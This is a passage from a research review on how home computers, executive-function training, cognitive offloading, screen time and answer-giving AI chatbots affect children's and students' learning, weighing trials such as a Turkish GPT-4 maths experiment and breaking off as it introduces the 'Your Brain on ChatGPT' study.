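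*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) then used ten years of records from 531 schools. Pupils in the laptop schools were about as likely as other pupils to finish primary or secondary school or go to university, and they did about as well in secondary school. There was some evidence that fewer of them moved up a grade on time. They had better computer skills but no better cognitive skills, so the early gain on Raven's matrices either faded or was due to chance.

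A study of this size would very likely have detected a large effect, good or bad. But the pupils may not have used the laptops enough to be affected much. Teachers made limited use of them in lessons, and only about 40% of the laptops went home, because principals and parents feared that children would break or lose them. The study is good evidence about the effects of a government handing out laptops, but weaker evidence about the effects of a child spending hours a day on one.

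### What computer time replaced

The Romanian study partly supports parents' common worry that a computer takes time away from homework and reading. Children in families that won vouchers were about 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day. They were no more likely to use a computer for homework, and less likely to read for pleasure every day. They also seemed less likely to do an hour or more of homework a day, but the estimate was imprecise and varied with the method. The education ministry had offered 530 free digital lessons, but shops had to install them, and only 9% of families had any educational software.

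The winners in California gained almost as much computer time but did not spend less time on homework. Fairlie and Robinson suggest that computers were less of a novelty there, because pupils already used them at school. The Californian pupils also had less homework time to cut. They reported about 2.6 hours a week, while two-thirds of the Romanian children did more than an hour every day.

Lost study time may not explain all of the Romanian result. Children's average homework hours did not change significantly, and a third of a standard deviation is a large effect for about three hours of computer use a week. No experiment has separated lost homework from other possible causes, such as tiredness or distraction in class.

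The extra time on computers taught Romanian and Peruvian children to use them. In Lima, the skills carried over from the project's own unusual laptops to Windows computers, a case of near transfer. The Californian pupils did not get better at tasks such as saving a file, perhaps because they could already learn these at school.

Other studies mostly report small effects on school results. Malamud describes North Carolina research that followed the same pupils over time and found that home computers and the arrival of fast internet lowered maths and reading scores by 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations. In England, researchers who compared neighbouring homes with different broadband speeds found no effect on test scores or study time.

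What children do on a computer could matter more than having one. A trial in Beijing gave laptops loaded with tutoring software to some of 300 third-graders from migrant families. After nine months, the children with laptops did 0.17 SD better in maths in some analyses, but a simpler analysis found a gain of 0.07 SD, which could be chance. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* (2025) found that a free-laptop scheme in India raised pupils' basic maths scores by about 2%. It compared score changes between pupils the scheme could have reached and other pupils, which works only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

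### Parents' rules

The fall in grades in Romania was smaller in families with rules about homework. The table shows the difference in grades, on the ten-point scale, between children whose families won a voucher and those whose families did not.

| Subject | No homework rules | Homework rules |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Romanian | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| English | −0.42 | −0.08 |

Winning a computer voucher reduced the share of children who did at least an hour of homework a day by about 10 percentage points in families without homework rules, and by about 2 points in families with them. Children with homework rules gained as much in computer skills, so the rules seem to have protected study time without stopping children from learning to use the computer. But parents chose their own rules, and strict parents may help their children in other ways. The interviewers also asked about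 the rules after the computers had arrived. The difference in maths could be due to chance.

Rules about computer use made no difference to the fall in grades. Malamud and Pop-Eleches suggest that encouraging homework may work better than restricting the computer. Their data are not a good test of this, though, because the rules may not have restricted computer use much. In families without vouchers, children with computer rules used computers four hours a week more than children without them, presumably because few parents make rules about a computer they do not own. Even in families with vouchers, children with rules used computers slightly more.

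Fairlie and Robinson asked about rules before anyone received a computer, which avoids part of this problem. Among children with a curfew, those who won a computer spent about 1.2 hours more a week on games and social networks than those who didn't. Among children without a curfew, the difference was about 2.9 hours. But the computers had no clear effect on either group's grades or test scores, and limits on television made no difference.

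Malamud helped run an experiment in Chile that tested whether parents can influence their children's internet use. The participants were 7,700 parents of children in Grades 7 and 8 who had received free laptops and a year's internet. Some parents got a weekly text message for 14 weeks saying how much data their child had downloaded and how this compared with a typical child. Their households used 6 to 10% less internet than households that got only a general reminder, and the difference lasted for weeks after the messages stopped. Offering parents help installing parental-control software had no significant effect. Malamud reports the effect on internet use but not on schoolwork, so we can't tell whether the children learned more.

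### How much these trials can say about AI

The trials make it unlikely that a few extra hours a week on a general-purpose computer greatly harms children's reasoning within a year or two. In every trial that tested reasoning, scores rose or stayed about the same. The Romanian computers lowered school grades but not reasoning scores, so a tool can harm schoolwork without making children worse at reasoning in general.

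There is less evidence about heavy use. Fewer than 6% of the Californian winners spent ten or more hours a week on games and social networks on their home computers. The children who lost the lottery still used computers for about four hours a week, mostly at school or in places such as libraries, so the trials compared some computer use with somewhat more. The trials also took place before most children had smartphones, and tested children from poor families, whose results may differ from those of children who have always had a computer.

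The children in these trials also had to do most of the thinking in their schoolwork themselves, since a word processor does not write the essay. The clearest harm seems to have come from children playing games when they might have been studying. A chatbot that gives answers could reduce how much a child learns while studying, and records of study time would not show this.

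## Executive function: whether tools can affect attention, planning and self-control

In Romania, home computers seem to have lowered grades partly because children played games when they might have been studying. Choosing homework over a game, sticking with it and noticing mistakes all draw on executive function, the mental abilities that control attention and action. Children need these abilities in every lesson, so a tool that weakened them could harm learning well beyond the subject in which the child used it.

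### Three abilities and how psychologists test them

Most psychologists divide executive function into working memory, inhibition and switching.

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, such as remembering the carried ten while adding 47 and 38. In one common test, a child hears a few numbers, like 5, 2, 9, and repeats them backwards. A typical five-year-old can manage two numbers and an adult four or five.

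Inhibition is the ability to hold back an automatic response. In the go/no-go task, a child presses a button as fast as possible whenever a common picture appears, but must not press it for a rare one. After a long run of common pictures, many children press it for the rare one too. *Inhibitory Control in Children 4–10 Years of Age* describes a version that children can do while researchers measure activity in the front of the brain.

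Switching is the ability to change from one rule or approach to another. In the card-sorting task for preschoolers, a child might sort pictures of red rabbits and blue boats by colour, then by shape. Three-year-olds tend to keep sorting by the old rule, while five-year-olds switch easily, according to *Enhancing Chinese preschoolers' executive function via mindfulness training*. Many three-year-olds can state the new rule while still sorting by the old one.

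Planning uses all three abilities. A pupil planning an essay has to keep the question in mind, leave out interesting facts that don't answer it, and change the outline when a paragraph doesn't fit.

Researchers also measure self-control by asking parents and teachers how a child behaves. In a 2013 review, Maggie Toplak and her colleagues found that these ratings correlate only weakly with laboratory tasks, typically at about 0.19. A child can do well on a five-minute button-pressing game and still be unable to sit through a lesson, so results from one kind of measure may not hold for the other.

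### How executive function grows

Executive function changes a great deal in the preschool years (Moriguchi and Hiraki, *Prefrontal cortex and executive function in young children*, 2013) and keeps improving for more than a decade. Susan Gathercole and colleagues studied over 700 children and found steady gains in working memory from age 4 to 15. In 2023, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues combined test results from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35. Scores rose quickly between 10 and 15, then more slowly, and reached adult levels at about 18 to 20. Brain scans suggest that inhibition keeps maturing into early adulthood (*Protracted Maturation of Proactive and Reactive Systems Predicts Cognitive Stability and Psychopathology*, 2026).

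The slow development of executive function does not show that it depends on practice, although critics often treat it as a reason to worry because children now use digital tools throughout those years. Children also grow taller until their late teens without practising.

A 2017 German study by Garvin Brod, Silvia Bunge and Yee Lee Shing provides better evidence that experience matters. The researchers followed five-year-olds born close to the school-entry cut-off, some of whom started first grade that year while others stayed in kindergarten, where children mostly play. The two groups were almost the same age, but the first-graders improved more over the year on a test of executive function. Sitting still and following instructions every day seems to have helped, although parents near the cut-off had some say in when their child started.

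### Why critics worry

A twelve-year-old writing a page on her own about why the Roman Empire fell has to choose three causes, put them in order, keep going when she gets bored, and notice when she repeats herself. A chatbot can do all of this for her. A calculator still leaves the pupil to plan and check a word problem, so critics think chatbots could remove a kind of practice that earlier tools did not.

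*Outsourcing cognition* presents an academic version of this worry, distinguishing tools that support a person's own thinking, such as reminders, from tools that replace it and from chronic reliance that breaks it down, in which people stop monitoring their own work and become dependent. It classifies possible effects and reports no new data. Tech Policy Press' *Beta Testing Childhood* cites high-school students who did worse in maths after losing access to an AI chatbot, and raises the question of what the equivalent loss would be in a seven-year-old whose working memory is still developing. That trial measured maths, so it cannot show whether working memory changed. Some experiments have also found that people give up sooner on problems after AI help, but they tested persistence over minutes, not years.

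The worry that tools weaken executive function assumes that executive function matters for how children's lives turn out, that it depends on the kind of practice tools remove, and that losing practice at one task weakens it in others. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions, mostly in studies that were not about digital tools.

### Does childhood self-control predict adult life?

The best-known evidence linking childhood self-control to adult outcomes comes from a 2011 study by Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues. They followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, and combined ratings of their self-control between the ages of 3 and 11 from parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves. At 32, those with less self-control as children were on average in worse health, had less money and were more likely to have a criminal conviction. Of the fifth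 with the lowest self-control, 43% had a conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the highest. Differences in IQ and parents' social class did not explain the pattern.

Families differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at about 500 pairs of British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking, misbehaving and doing badly at school at twelve. Twins share a home, so differences between families cannot explain this. But one twin may have had a harder birth or an attention disorder that caused both the poor self-control and the later trouble.

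Links of this kind can weaken when researchers study them more closely. In the marshmallow experiments, preschool children who waited longer for a second treat did better as teenagers. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the analysis in 2018 with over 900 children from a wider range of families. The link with achievement at 15 was half as strong as in the original research, and it fell by a further two-thirds once they accounted for family background and the child's early abilities.

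Executive function also predicts school marks. Robin Jacob and Julia Parkinson reviewed 67 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.3 between executive function and achievement, in reading and maths and at every age. They found surprisingly little evidence that improving a child's executive function also improves achievement. Many programmes that raised executive function left marks unchanged or were tested without measuring marks, and some changed so much else in the classroom that the source of any gain was unclear.

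### What happens when children practise

Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) studied 235 children aged 6 to 13 in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*. At the start, children with better cognitive control, a near-synonym for executive function, also did better at school and on a reasoning test, and were more willing to wait for a larger reward. The training intervention failed despite these strong correlations.

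The researchers then randomly assigned the children to one of two versions of the same computer game for eight weeks. In one version a signal meant the child should stop, and in the other it meant the child should respond quickly. The stopping group improved from stopping on 56% of attempts to 62%, while the other group did not improve. The gain on closely related tasks remained a year later. But the two groups did not differ in school achievement, reasoning, creativity, decision-making, mental health or any of the brain measures. Both groups' reasoning scores rose by five to seven points, presumably because they had taken the test before. Without the comparison group, the rise might have looked like a benefit of the training.

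Other training studies have mostly had similar results. In 2019, Reka Kassai and her colleagues pooled experiments that trained one part of executive function in children. The trained ability improved by about 0.44 SD, but untrained parts improved by only about 0.11 SD, which could have been chance. So a child who practises holding numbers in mind gets better at similar tasks but not noticeably better at holding back a response. In the same year, Deniz Aksayli, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial working-memory programme, and found effects close to zero on attention, intelligence, language and maths.

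### The trial in Mainz

One large trial of the same programme had a very different result. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 31 first-grade classes in Mainz, Germany, with 572 children aged six or seven. Fifteen classes, chosen at random, did Cogmed for half an hour every school day for five weeks in place of a maths or German lesson. The other 16 had their normal lessons.

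Soon after the training, the trained children scored about 0.4 SD higher on a test of working memory for shapes and positions, the skill most of the exercises had practised, but did no better on anything else. Six months later they were ahead by about 0.24 SD in both geometry and Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test used in the home-computer trials. After a year their lead in geometry had grown to 0.38 SD, and they also made fewer errors on a go/no-go task (0.33 SD). The training never improved their arithmetic or their sustained attention on a dull letter-spotting exercise.

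Three years after training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter a Gymnasium, the academic type of German secondary school. In the classes without training, 86% of children whose mothers had a university degree went to a Gymnasium, compared with 54% of other children. Twelve and a half hours of computer exercises seem to have had an effect about half the size of this gap.

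Berger and colleagues argue that working memory makes later learning easier, so gains build up over time and most studies stop measuring too soon. This would explain why the gains appeared late, whereas effects in education more often fade out. Ganesan and colleagues' finding of no gains after a year is harder to explain, though they trained inhibition rather than working memory and included older children.

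There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. After a correction for the small number of classes, the increase in Gymnasium entry could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 29 points. The researchers relied on parents to report the type of school and had answers for only 69% of the children. The gain on Raven's matrices is no longer significant after a stricter correction for the number of outcomes measured. The people testing the children did not know who had trained, but the teachers did, and German primary teachers usually advise parents on secondary schools. The trained classes also had a research assistant in the room and a novel activity. Berger and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the gains, partly because the gains were in specific skills that rely on visual memory, but the size of the effects on untrained skills surprised them.

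For comparison, Gehan Roberts and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 452 Australian children of about the same age, all with low working memory, to Cogmed or ordinary teaching. Some gains in visual memory lasted a year but were gone after two. The trained children were no better at reading and slightly worse at maths, perhaps because they had missed lessons. Choosing children with low working memory does not obviously explain why the results differed from those in Mainz, where such children gained about as much as their classmates. Training whole classes might explain the Mainz results, if children who concentrate better make lessons calmer for one another. Until someone repeats the Mainz trial, it is reasonable to treat it as a serious exception to a large body of disappointing results.

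### Losing practice

These results weaken the case for commercial brain training, but they should mostly reassure parents worried about chatbots. If practice at one task rarely improves others, a pupil who lets a chatbot plan her history essays should lose skill mainly in planning such essays. That would still be a loss, but it would not make her more impulsive or forgetful in general.

The prediction that chatbots will weaken general self-control assumes that everyday practice transfers widely. If it does, good training should also strengthen self-control, but most of the trials suggest that training doesn't. The Mainz trial is the best evidence for the critics' view, because an ability that 25 short sessions can improve for a year might also suffer if children practised it less.

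Removing practice may affect children more than adding it does, however. The children in the training trials already spent every day following rules, waiting their turn and remembering instructions, so a few more hours may have made little difference. A chatbot used every day for ten years could remove far more practice than any of these programmes added. Nobody has run a trial that takes practice away, but the comparison of first-graders with kindergartners suggests that a whole year of different daily demands has an effect. The training results therefore make general harm from light use unlikely, but leave the effect of very heavy use open.

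### When children choose to offload

How much practice a tool removes also depends on when children choose to use it. Armitage, Bulley and Redshaw (2020), in *Developmental origins of cognitive offloading*, gave puzzles to 258 children aged 4 to 11, who could solve them in their heads or by turning a turntable. In the first of two studies, children compared an upright figure with a rotated one and decided whether both had the same arm raised. Children of all ages used the turntable more when the figure was further from upright and so harder to rotate mentally. Even four- and five-year-olds knew those puzzles were harder.

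Children took longer to learn when a tool is useless. In the second study, they saw a sheet of upside-down stick figures and counted either those with blue faces or those with raised arms. Turning the sheet the right way up makes it easier to count raised arms but not blue faces. Older children were more likely to turn it only when it helped. Some children in the first study tilted their heads to look at the rotated figure, although this tilted their view of both figures and did not make them more accurate.

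Young children can find outside help when they have no other way to succeed. Armitage, Taylor and colleagues (2022) report in *Young children spontaneously devise an optimal external solution to a cognitive problem* that even four- and five-year-olds did so when they could expect to be uncertain later. Planning ahead for help is harder. Dicken, Suddendorf and colleagues gave children a limited number of tokens to mark hiding places they would need to remember. Eight- and nine-year-olds saved more tokens for the hard rounds, while six- and seven-year-olds saw the need only afterwards.

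Children may know a task will be hard well before they act on that knowledge. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes an experiment with children aged about 7 to 13, who had to remember to do either one thing or three. Those over eleven set many more reminders when they had three things to remember. Those under nine set as many for one thing as for three, even though they predicted correctly that they would forget more with three.

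In a memory experiment with pairs of words, children of about 7 to 11 used memory aids too little, and pupils of about 12 to 15 used them too much (*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*). If this holds for chatbots, over-reliance may be a bigger problem in secondary school than in primary school, whereas New York's ban covers the younger grades. But memorising word pairs is very different from doing homework, and a single experiment is weak evidence for a policy.

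*Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* (Armitage, Jones and Redshaw, 2025) tested whether children who have to use a tool all the time go on using it without thinking. The study used the stick figures with 128 children aged six to nine. For eight rounds, half the children had to turn every sheet, even when turning was pointless, and the other half were not allowed to turn any. After that, all the children could choose whether to turn the sheets.

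The children who had been made to turn every sheet did not turn more sheets needlessly afterwards. Those aged eight and nine also turned sheets more often than the others when it helped, perhaps because they had experienced when turning helped and when it didn't. By contrast, adults in the trivia experiment described earlier kept using Google for easy questions after using it for hard ones. One reason may be that Google still helped a little with easy questions, while turning the sheet did not help with colours. A chatbot is more like Google, since it can save at least some effort on nearly any homework.

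Turning the sheet did not make the children quicker overall, or more accurate when they could choose whether to turn it. It only made the counting less effortful, and the researchers suggest that the children may have wanted to think less rather than do better. That motive is harmless with stick figures but a poor basis for deciding when to ask a chatbot for help with an essay. The experiment took a single session, so it does not show what children would do after years of routine offloading.

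### Time without a plan

Children may also learn to direct themselves when they have time that nobody else organises. In 2014, Jane Barker and her colleagues asked the parents of 70 six- and seven-year-olds how the children spent their time. They classed activities such as free play and family outings as less structured, and classed lessons, organised sport and homework as structured.

The researchers tested the children's self-direction by asking them to name as many things of one kind as they could, such as animals. Children who do well usually organise the task without being told to, for instance by naming all the farm animals they can think of before moving on to zoo animals. Children with more unstructured time did better on this test, and those with more structured time did worse. Time use was unrelated to performance on a test in which the children only had to follow the experimenter's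 rules.

The study found a correlation in a small group, and parents may give more freedom to children who already manage themselves well. The result seems to conflict with the German finding that a year of school improves executive function, but the two studies tested different things. Formal lessons may help children follow rules that someone else sets, and free time may help them set their own.

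An AI tutor that guides pupils instead of giving them answers may still offer little practice at planning. It leaves the solution to the pupil but usually chooses the next problem, breaks it into steps and decides when the pupil has done enough. A child could get plenty of practice at algebra this way but little at deciding what to work on. No one has tested whether this happens. A good tutor could also hand these decisions over gradually, as a good teacher does.

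### Screen time

Most research on children's devices and self-control concerns total screen time. In a 2019 study, Sheri Madigan and her colleagues followed 2,441 mothers and their children in Calgary. Children who spent more time on screens at two and three did slightly worse on developmental checks at three and five, respectively. The standardised effects were −0.08 and −0.06, so a child whose screen time was one standard deviation above average would score less than a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Low scores did not predict more screen time later, which is some evidence against the idea that parents give more screen time to children who are already behind. But the checks were questionnaires that covered speech, movement and social skills, and did not test executive function separately.

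Chaelin Ra and her colleagues (2018) studied 2,587 pupils in Los Angeles who were 15 or 16 and had no marked symptoms of attention-deficit disorder. Over the next two years, about 4.6% of pupils who did none of 14 digital activities many times a day reported such symptoms, compared with 10.5% of those who did all 14 that often. The second figure comes from only 51 pupils, so it represents about five teenagers. The pupils reported their own symptoms, and restless pupils may have used their phones more before their symptoms became marked.

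Studies that test executive function directly are often small. In *Tablet Use Affects Preschoolers' Executive Function* (2021), Li, Wu and colleagues gave the card-sorting task to 38 Chinese preschoolers. The 16 heavy tablet users sorted fewer cards correctly than the eight who never used tablets. Despite its title, the study cannot show that tablets caused the difference, because the researchers tested the children only once and did not decide who used a tablet. Juan Carlos Bustamante and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 studies of children under six and found no reliable overall link between screen time and executive function.

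Confounding affects nearly all of this research. Parents who are poor, exhausted or ill may rely more on screens, and their children may have more trouble concentrating for other reasons. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but they rarely know how well a family sleeps or how a child behaved as a baby. The home internet trial in Lima avoided this problem by assigning access at random. It found no effect on working memory or the other cognitive tests, although it lasted less than a year.

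Screen time is also a poor measure of cognitive offloading, because it counts an hour of cartoons, an hour of chess and an hour of copying a chatbot's answers the same. Even if long hours of cartoons are harmful, that is little evidence about how a tool that plans a child's homework affects attention.

### Six-year-olds in the scanner

In October 2026, news articles described a brain-imaging study of young children using ChatGPT. *Brain scans suggest first graders don't engage their control networks like adults* (Dolan, 2026) reports that six-year-olds did not coordinate the brain's control networks as adults did. The researchers gave this as a reason for adults to guide children.

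*Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity* compared 15 children aged six or seven with 16 adults. Each person spent five minutes in a scanner developing ideas with ChatGPT from the same prompt. The researchers measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Adults had stronger connections within the frontoparietal network, which is involved in control, and between it and networks involved in attention. Despite the "lower creativity" in the title, the two groups scored about the same on a creativity test outside the scanner.

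The study cannot show that ChatGPT harms children, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The brain's control networks are still maturing at six, so children would probably have weaker connections than adults even if they were talking to a teacher or telling a story. Young children also move more in a scanner, which distorts measurements of connectivity. The researchers scanned each person during only one conversation, so they could not see whether using the chatbot had changed anything.

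Even a real drop in brain connectivity would be hard to interpret. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led a study of adults writing essays with ChatGPT, said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It can mean that people are more engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

Tzipi Horowitz-Kraus, the neuroscientist who led the imaging study, has also linked longer screen time to weaker connections between visual and control regions in children aged 8 to 12. In her February 2026 talk, *Progressing or Regressing?*, she advised that children's use of AI should be "timed and explicitly guided". That may be good advice, but testing it would require comparing how well children plan and concentrate without a chatbot after some have used one with guidance, some have used one alone and some have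 not used one.

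## AI chatbots that give answers

Researchers have hardly begun to test whether chatbots change how well children plan and concentrate, but several experiments have tested whether people learn a task less well when a chatbot does it for them. The best-known experiment with school pupils took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

### Finding the equation of a line

In the problem, eleventh-graders had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

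A pupil working alone needs a plan. Parallel lines have the same slope, so she can find the slope of the given line and then find the line with that slope through the point. She rearranges the given equation as y = (2/3)x + 5/3, which shows that the slope is 2/3, and writes y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2). This simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. To check her work, she can put the point into her equation, which gives −4 − 9 + 13 = 0, and confirm that x and y have the same multipliers as in the given equation, so the lines are parallel.

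A calculator would barely help her, because the problem contains almost no arithmetic, but an answer-giving chatbot can do nearly all of the work. She pastes in the question, gets the plan, the working and the final equation together, and only has to copy the equation onto her sheet. Possibly nobody checks the equation, because she assumes the chatbot has. She could read the working and learn from it, as she might from a worked example in a textbook, but she doesn't have to.

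Many pupils at the school tried only to get the answer. In each of four lessons, about half to two-thirds of the opening messages to a plain chatbot either repeated the question or asked for the answer.

Other classes used a guided tutor that ran on the same AI model. It was instructed to ask what the pupil had done so far and to give only enough help for her to continue. If she had not started, it was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she thought the slope was 2, a mistake her teachers expected, it was to warn her only that the equation was not yet in the right form, so she still had to do the algebra herself.

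### The trial in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes in Grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17). The school already placed pupils in ordinary classes at random. The researchers then assigned each class to one of three conditions, as far as the timetable and a stock of 52 laptops allowed. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school had not filled those at random.

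Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the semester, which together covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, and the pupils practised on set problems. They then put everything away and took an exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades, and the researchers hired outside graders to mark the papers.

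The conditions differed only during practice. One group of classes used textbooks and notes as usual. Another also had a chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The model had a short instruction to help with the problem. The third group had the guided tutor, whose instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected. The table gives average marks out of 100, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and some other differences.

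| Help during practice | Practice marks | Exam marks, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided GPT-4 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice marks were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with the guided version. On the exam, which pupils took without assistance, those who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks. The invented fractions classes at the start of this report followed the same pattern.

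### Why 17% is also 0.19 SD

The loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, which is 17% of the textbook group's average of 32.1 and 0.19 of that group's standard deviation (SD) of 27.7. The percentage looks large partly because the exam was hard. If the textbook group had averaged 80 with the same spread of marks, the same loss would have been only 7% of the average, but the effect size would still have been 0.19 SD.

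Some harm is likely, but the size of the loss is also uncertain. The 17% estimate is the midpoint of a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 1 mark to 10. The loss was 3.5 marks in a simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had registered before the trial, and between about 4 and 7 marks in other reasonable analyses.

In these sessions, pupils who used the guided tutor earned more than twice as many practice marks as the textbook group but learned about as much. They scored 0.4 marks lower on the exam, with a confidence interval from about 3 marks lower to 2 marks higher. The trial therefore rules out both a large loss and a large gain.

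Unlike the plain version, the guided version withheld answers and also had correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't show how much each change mattered.

### Copying or being misled

The researchers asked GPT-4 for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. So pupils might have done badly on the exam because they had learned mistakes from the chatbot.

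Bastani and colleagues think copying is the more likely explanation. Where the chatbot tended to use a wrong method, pupils with access to it lost marks in practice but did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Pupils who had learned the wrong method should have repeated it in the exam. They also lost about as many practice marks when the chatbot made arithmetic errors as when it used a wrong method, although teenagers who were reading the working should have caught arithmetic errors more easily. This evidence is indirect and the estimates are rough, but it fits what the pupils typed.

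Pupils with the guided tutor sent more messages per problem than those with the plain chatbot. By the fourth session, the guided-tutor pupils most often began by attempting an answer, while the plain-chatbot pupils still most often began by asking for one.

The pupils misjudged their own learning. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used the guided tutor overestimated their exam results. People who have just used a search engine similarly overestimate their own knowledge.

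The trial was short, given how heavily people rely on its results. Each class spent at most six hours in the sessions, including the teacher's review and the exams, and each exam came straight after practice. The 17% is an average over four such exams and doesn't measure what pupils knew at the end of the year. The school was also unusual, since over three-quarters of the pupils had two parents with degrees and more than 60% had a private tutor, who may help a pupil recover quickly from a wasted lesson.

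### Giving up sooner

The Turkish trial measured marks, so it can't show whether pupils who had used a chatbot also tried less hard without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in three online experiments with American adults. They recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,058.

In two of the experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college-entrance test. About half, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem. The table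 compares results on those last three problems for people who had just used AI and people who never had it.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The losses in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 SD. The first figure is too high to trust because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach 3 by asking the AI. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak performers. The repeat experiment excluded people based on a short test beforehand, and the loss fell by more than half. The difference in skipping also became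 too small to distinguish from chance.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, and in each experiment the increase in skipping was about half as large as the drop in problems solved. Much of the apparent drop in skill may therefore be a drop in effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone then feels slow. People who were given answers also had less chance to learn that they could solve the problems themselves.

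In the repeat experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Asking for hints may not have caused this difference, because people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who had left the AI alone solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it, although the two groups had practised in almost the same way. This is probably because keen or able people ignored the AI. The same kind of selection could explain why the people who wanted answers did badly. They had done about as well as everyone else on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems.

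The researchers paid participants the same regardless of how many problems they solved, and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. A pupil sitting an exam has more reason to keep going. The experiments show that getting easy answers for a few minutes can make adults less willing to work at the next problem, but they can't show that this reluctance lasts beyond the session, let alone becomes a trait.

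### Undergraduates who learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain from AI use. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on the topic. Students in some computer rooms, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others had a search engine, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then took a five-question test without any aids. About a week later, without advance notice, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again unaided.

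Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, a gain of 0.28 SD (0.27 in an earlier version of the paper). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD. About half of the gain lasted when measured in percentage points, but three-quarters when measured in standard deviations, because scores varied less on the later, longer test. The later gain was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Their unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

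Part of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the one-week result is more reliable.

The chat logs again suggest that the kind of use matters. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% had it work with them, mostly by explaining ideas, and 9% had it do the work. The second group's essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI that day, but slightly worse a week later. However, this group had only about six students, and they chose to work that way.

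Several things could explain why these students gained and the Turkish pupils lost. The undergraduates were learning new facts and ideas, which a chatbot that answers questions is good at providing. The pupils were practising a method their teacher had just explained, and the chatbot did the work for them. The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time, so those who saved time on writing spent it reading and searching, whereas someone doing homework can stop. Contractor and Reyes make this point and do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. The undergraduates were also older and academically strong, so they were probably better at knowing what to ask.

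Fan summarises other trials of ordinary chatbots, which found losses or no difference. Among 117 people who wrote essays, those with ChatGPT wrote better ones but gained no more knowledge than the rest. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a quiz than those who learned without it. In the trial with the longest delay before testing, 120 undergraduates studied with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

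Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other trials of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests. Many of those trials tested tutors that researchers had restricted or customised, so the average is weak evidence about the plain chatbots that most pupils have on their phones.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

People who say that chatbots stunt thinking often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study led by Nataliya Kosmyna at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her team divided 54 adults into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tool, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

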